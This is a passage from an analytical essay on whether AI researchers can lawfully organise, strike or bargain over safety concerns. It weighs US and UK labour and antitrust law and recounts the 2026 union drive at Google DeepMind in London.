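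He argues more convincingly that frontier AI companies could not easily replace dozens of researchers anyway. Wronged workers can win reinstatement and back pay, but often only after years of litigation, so a company's fear of losing its best people may protect workers better than any court. But the people most willing to strike over safety may not be those whose absence would stop a product. OpenAI was prepared to dismiss three safety researchers in October, and a walkout would worry it far more if the engineers who train its models joined.

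### Three demands

Suppose a group of OpenAI researchers adopts Alexander's proposal. How much the law helps them depends on what they ask for.

They might start with protection from retaliation, such as a rule that the company must give written reasons and an independent hearing before dismissing anyone for raising a safety concern. Discipline and dismissal are clearly working conditions, so the law would protect the researchers if they made this demand together, publicised it or went on strike over it, and a certified union could require the company to bargain about it. Alexander recommends the demand partly because he believes OpenAI's accusations against the three researchers were false. The public evidence doesn't establish that, but staff have good reason to want a fair procedure even if the accusations were true.

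A demand for more staff on safety teams is less certain. If the researchers say that six people are doing the work of ten and can't finish their tests in normal hours, they are complaining about workload. In 1980 a federal appeals court sided with a New York nurse who had helped prepare a critical report on her hospital, partly about understaffing, for an accreditation body. If the researchers say only that six people are too few to protect the public, their case is closer to that of the nurses who called the hotline. They would be wise to make both points and keep records of their hours.

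Alexander also suggests that fear of automation could connect safety with working conditions. If AI systems start doing AI research, researchers may lose their jobs whatever else happens, and they can protest about that together. This is a sound argument for a demand about how the company introduces automation, but it would be less convincing if the researchers asked for a halt to all work on more capable models and mentioned their jobs only briefly.

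The third demand is the hardest. Alexander imagines OpenAI ordering its researchers to build a "looped transformer", a model that passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so may do more of its reasoning where researchers can't read it. Staff might refuse because such a model is harder to monitor. Their concern would be the danger to everyone, and Alexander accepts that a general catastrophe probably doesn't count as a working condition just because it would also affect the workplace.

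American labour law protects a full strike much better than a partial one. Researchers who refuse one assignment while still drawing their salaries are generally unprotected, even if their grievance is about working conditions. To gain protection, they would have to stop work altogether, and the company could then argue that the strike was about product design rather than working conditions.

Researchers could improve their position by asking for a contract term that bars the company from disciplining any researcher who declines to work on a model that fails an agreed monitoring test. Section 7 would probably protect a joint request for this term, because it concerns discipline and job duties. The company could still build the model with willing staff, but it might have trouble finding them if enough researchers declined.

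Alexander replies that staff can strike without legal protection and rely on the company's reluctance to fire them. Some could, such as a researcher who has offers from three rivals and so risks little. A junior colleague whose visa depends on her job risks much more, and an organiser ought to tell her so before she walks out.

### Unions at rival companies

Under the proposal, if Altman tells his staff that OpenAI must build the looped transformer before Anthropic does, the staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If they would, neither company needs to fear that the other will build it first. Alexander thinks workers could make such a deal more safely than executives, because antitrust authorities look less closely at unions.

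Executives have reason to be careful. The Irish Times cited two people who said AI companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. Good motives are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, and said such objections should go to Congress.

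The Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 exempt much ordinary union activity from antitrust law. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court said the exemption applies as long as a union acts in its own interest and does not combine with "non-labor groups". If the only parties to an agreement are researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and each group would strike only against its own employer, the researchers have a respectable argument that they are exempt.

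A court might still rule that the design of a model does not concern staff as workers. Two Supreme Court decisions from 1982 show how uncertain the outcome would be. Dockworkers had refused to handle Soviet cargo after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In one case, the Court held that the general ban on federal injunctions in labour disputes still applied despite their political motive. In the other, it held that their refusal was an illegal secondary boycott because it hurt companies that were not involved in any dispute between the dockworkers and their employers. OpenAI staff who stopped work to put pressure on Anthropic would run into the same rule.

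Alexander suggests that staff who trust their executives should organise so that they can make deals the executives can't. He hopes the exemption will be most useful here, but this is where it is weakest. Under *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a union can lose its exemption by agreeing with one set of employers to impose terms on their competitors. If Altman encouraged his staff to call their friends at Anthropic, a court could treat the arrangement as an agreement between the companies.

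Alexander admits that his example may be borderline legal, and that much would depend on whether it looked like "a nod-and-wink deal". He would welcome a borderline case anyway, because he expects it to bring good publicity, last for years and end in weak sanctions. Expecting weak sanctions is optimistic, because anyone whose business suffers from an antitrust violation can sue for three times the loss, and a small staff group could not pay even a small part of what a delayed AI model might cost.

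The staff can act together across companies more safely by lobbying for legislation, as employees did in "Pacing the Frontier". Antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby jointly, and their employees can do the same. A law restricting unmonitorable models would also bind Meta, whereas a deal between two unions would not.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have gone further towards a formal union than those at any other frontier AI company. In early May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Computer Weekly reported that they sought representation for at least 1,000 staff and gave management ten working days to agree or enter mediated talks.

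The CWU had announced a 98 per cent vote in favour, but only its members at DeepMind had voted (Fortune, 2026). If 100 of 1,000 staff were members and all voted, for example, 98 per cent would be 98 people. The result shows that the members were united but is little evidence of their colleagues' views.

The campaign grew out of anger at military use of Google's technology, particularly by Israel and the United States. Google denies that its technology is being used to harm civilians. Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* lists three demands: a renewed ban on developing AI for weapons and mass surveillance, independent ethics oversight, and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

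#### Google's response

Google turned down voluntary recognition in a letter of 19 May but offered to meet the unions for conciliation through Acas. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) presented the talks as a historic first. A spokesperson quoted in Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* called them "a standard next step". Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explained that the offer opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal, to impose recognition.

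As of 1 December, staff had not yet voted. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) reported that they would vote "soon" and that the union would represent 1,200 people if it won. Two supporters told her anonymously that management had first argued that unions were undemocratic, and now argued that staff could negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they worked on.

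Supporters also described management as timid and linked this partly to Liguori's resignation. She had published a DeepMind employment contract with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. According to Steinhorn, the company is now looking to amend such clauses retroactively. If it does, Liguori's resignation will have won her former colleagues a change that a year of organising had not, although the union drive may have made Google more willing to concede it.

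#### What recognition would give them

Google has a good argument on the narrow legal point. *Statutory Recognition*, the official guidance for applications made from 30 October 2026, confirms that a union recognised through the tribunal gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Even Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining on those three subjects. Winning the ballot would therefore not oblige Google to discuss military contracts.

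The scope can be wider if Google agrees. *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Lewis Silkin, says that collective agreements can also cover disciplinary matters and the "allocation of work or duties". A right to refuse military projects would fit under either heading. But these agreements are usually binding "in honour only", so the union could not sue Google for breaking one. DeepMind's staff would do better to have the right written into their individual contracts, where each of them could enforce it.

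| | Informal group in the US | Certified union in the US | Union recognised by the UK tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support needed | Two workers | Majority of votes cast | Majority of votes cast, or majority membership if the tribunal needs no ballot |
| Subjects the employer must bargain over | None | Pay, hours and working conditions | Pay, hours and holidays |
| Managers | Law excludes supervisors and managers | Law excludes supervisors and managers | Depends on the group the union represents |

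The union's main means of pressure is a strike, and British law limits the reasons for one. The dispute must mainly concern matters such as terms of employment, discipline or the allocation of work. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting a football final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning, the senior judge, suggested that it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. DeepMind's staff are asking for almost exactly this kind of term, so a strike for the right to refuse would be on firmer legal ground than a strike for a ban on weapons work.

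Since 30 October, new rules have given unions a right to seek access to workplaces. ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* reports that another union, Prospect, can now hold sessions in Google's offices. UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* adds that the agreement does not cover DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected.

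Organisers still have to be careful with company information. The games company Rockstar dismissed 31 British union members in October 2025, saying they belonged to a group that had shared confidential details of unreleased games in an online chat. The workers say Rockstar fired them for building a union. According to IBTimes UK's *Rockstar Staff to Vote on Union During GTA 6 Release Week*, closing submissions in the case were due in mid-November and the judge had set no date for a ruling. AI researchers who discuss grievances in a group chat could easily mention an unreleased model, which might give their employer a lawful reason to dismiss them.

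### Pay, jobs and majority support

Many of a union's members may have joined to get better pay. If they own shares in the company, a slower launch could cost them money. A union might also defend a member whom the company had rightly dismissed for poor security. Organisers who want a union to advance AI safety therefore risk being outvoted by its other members.

Workers' economic interests sometimes align with safety. The California Nurses Association campaigned for a 1999 law that limits how many patients a hospital can assign to each nurse. The law served patients, protected nurses' jobs and reduced their workload. Larger safety teams and fair dismissal procedures similarly benefit both employees and safety. Union members would not see the same double benefit in a pause in training unless they believed the next model would replace them.

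Staff also disagree about which dangers matter. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that Americans in the industry worried more about AI's threat to human existence than about military contracts. Liguori thinks the attention paid to "rogue" models lets executives avoid blame for what they are choosing to do now. A union could unite these groups around a right to refuse work on grounds of conscience, since each member could use it for her own reasons, but it would struggle to agree on a list of forbidden projects.

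Majority support is also unproven. Zvi estimated that roughly 4 per cent of staff at the leading companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", even though signing carried little risk at Anthropic or OpenAI. Many others may have agreed without signing, but a union would need more from them than a signature. Majority support matters less for an informal group, because two workers are enough for legal protection and a dozen key engineers may be enough for leverage, but there is still a risk that management will ask the other 96 per cent for their views.

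The organisers at DeepMind hope more than half of the 1,200 staff will vote. If 601 people voted and 301 said yes, the union would win with the support of a quarter of the staff. The older British rules also required yes votes from at least 40 per cent of the whole group, or 480 people. A union that won with 301 votes would have the same legal rights as one that won with 900, but Google would have much less reason to fear a strike.

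The CWU can also lose a bid for recognition. In its *Recognition Decision* (2026), the Central Arbitration Committee declared on 1 June that the CWU was not entitled to recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge, more than a year after the union applied. Under the statutory procedure, once the committee has accepted a union's application, that union cannot bring another for substantially the same group of workers for three years. If that procedure governs DeepMind's ballot and the staff vote no, the CWU could not apply again until the end of 2029, by which time the researchers may be much easier to replace.
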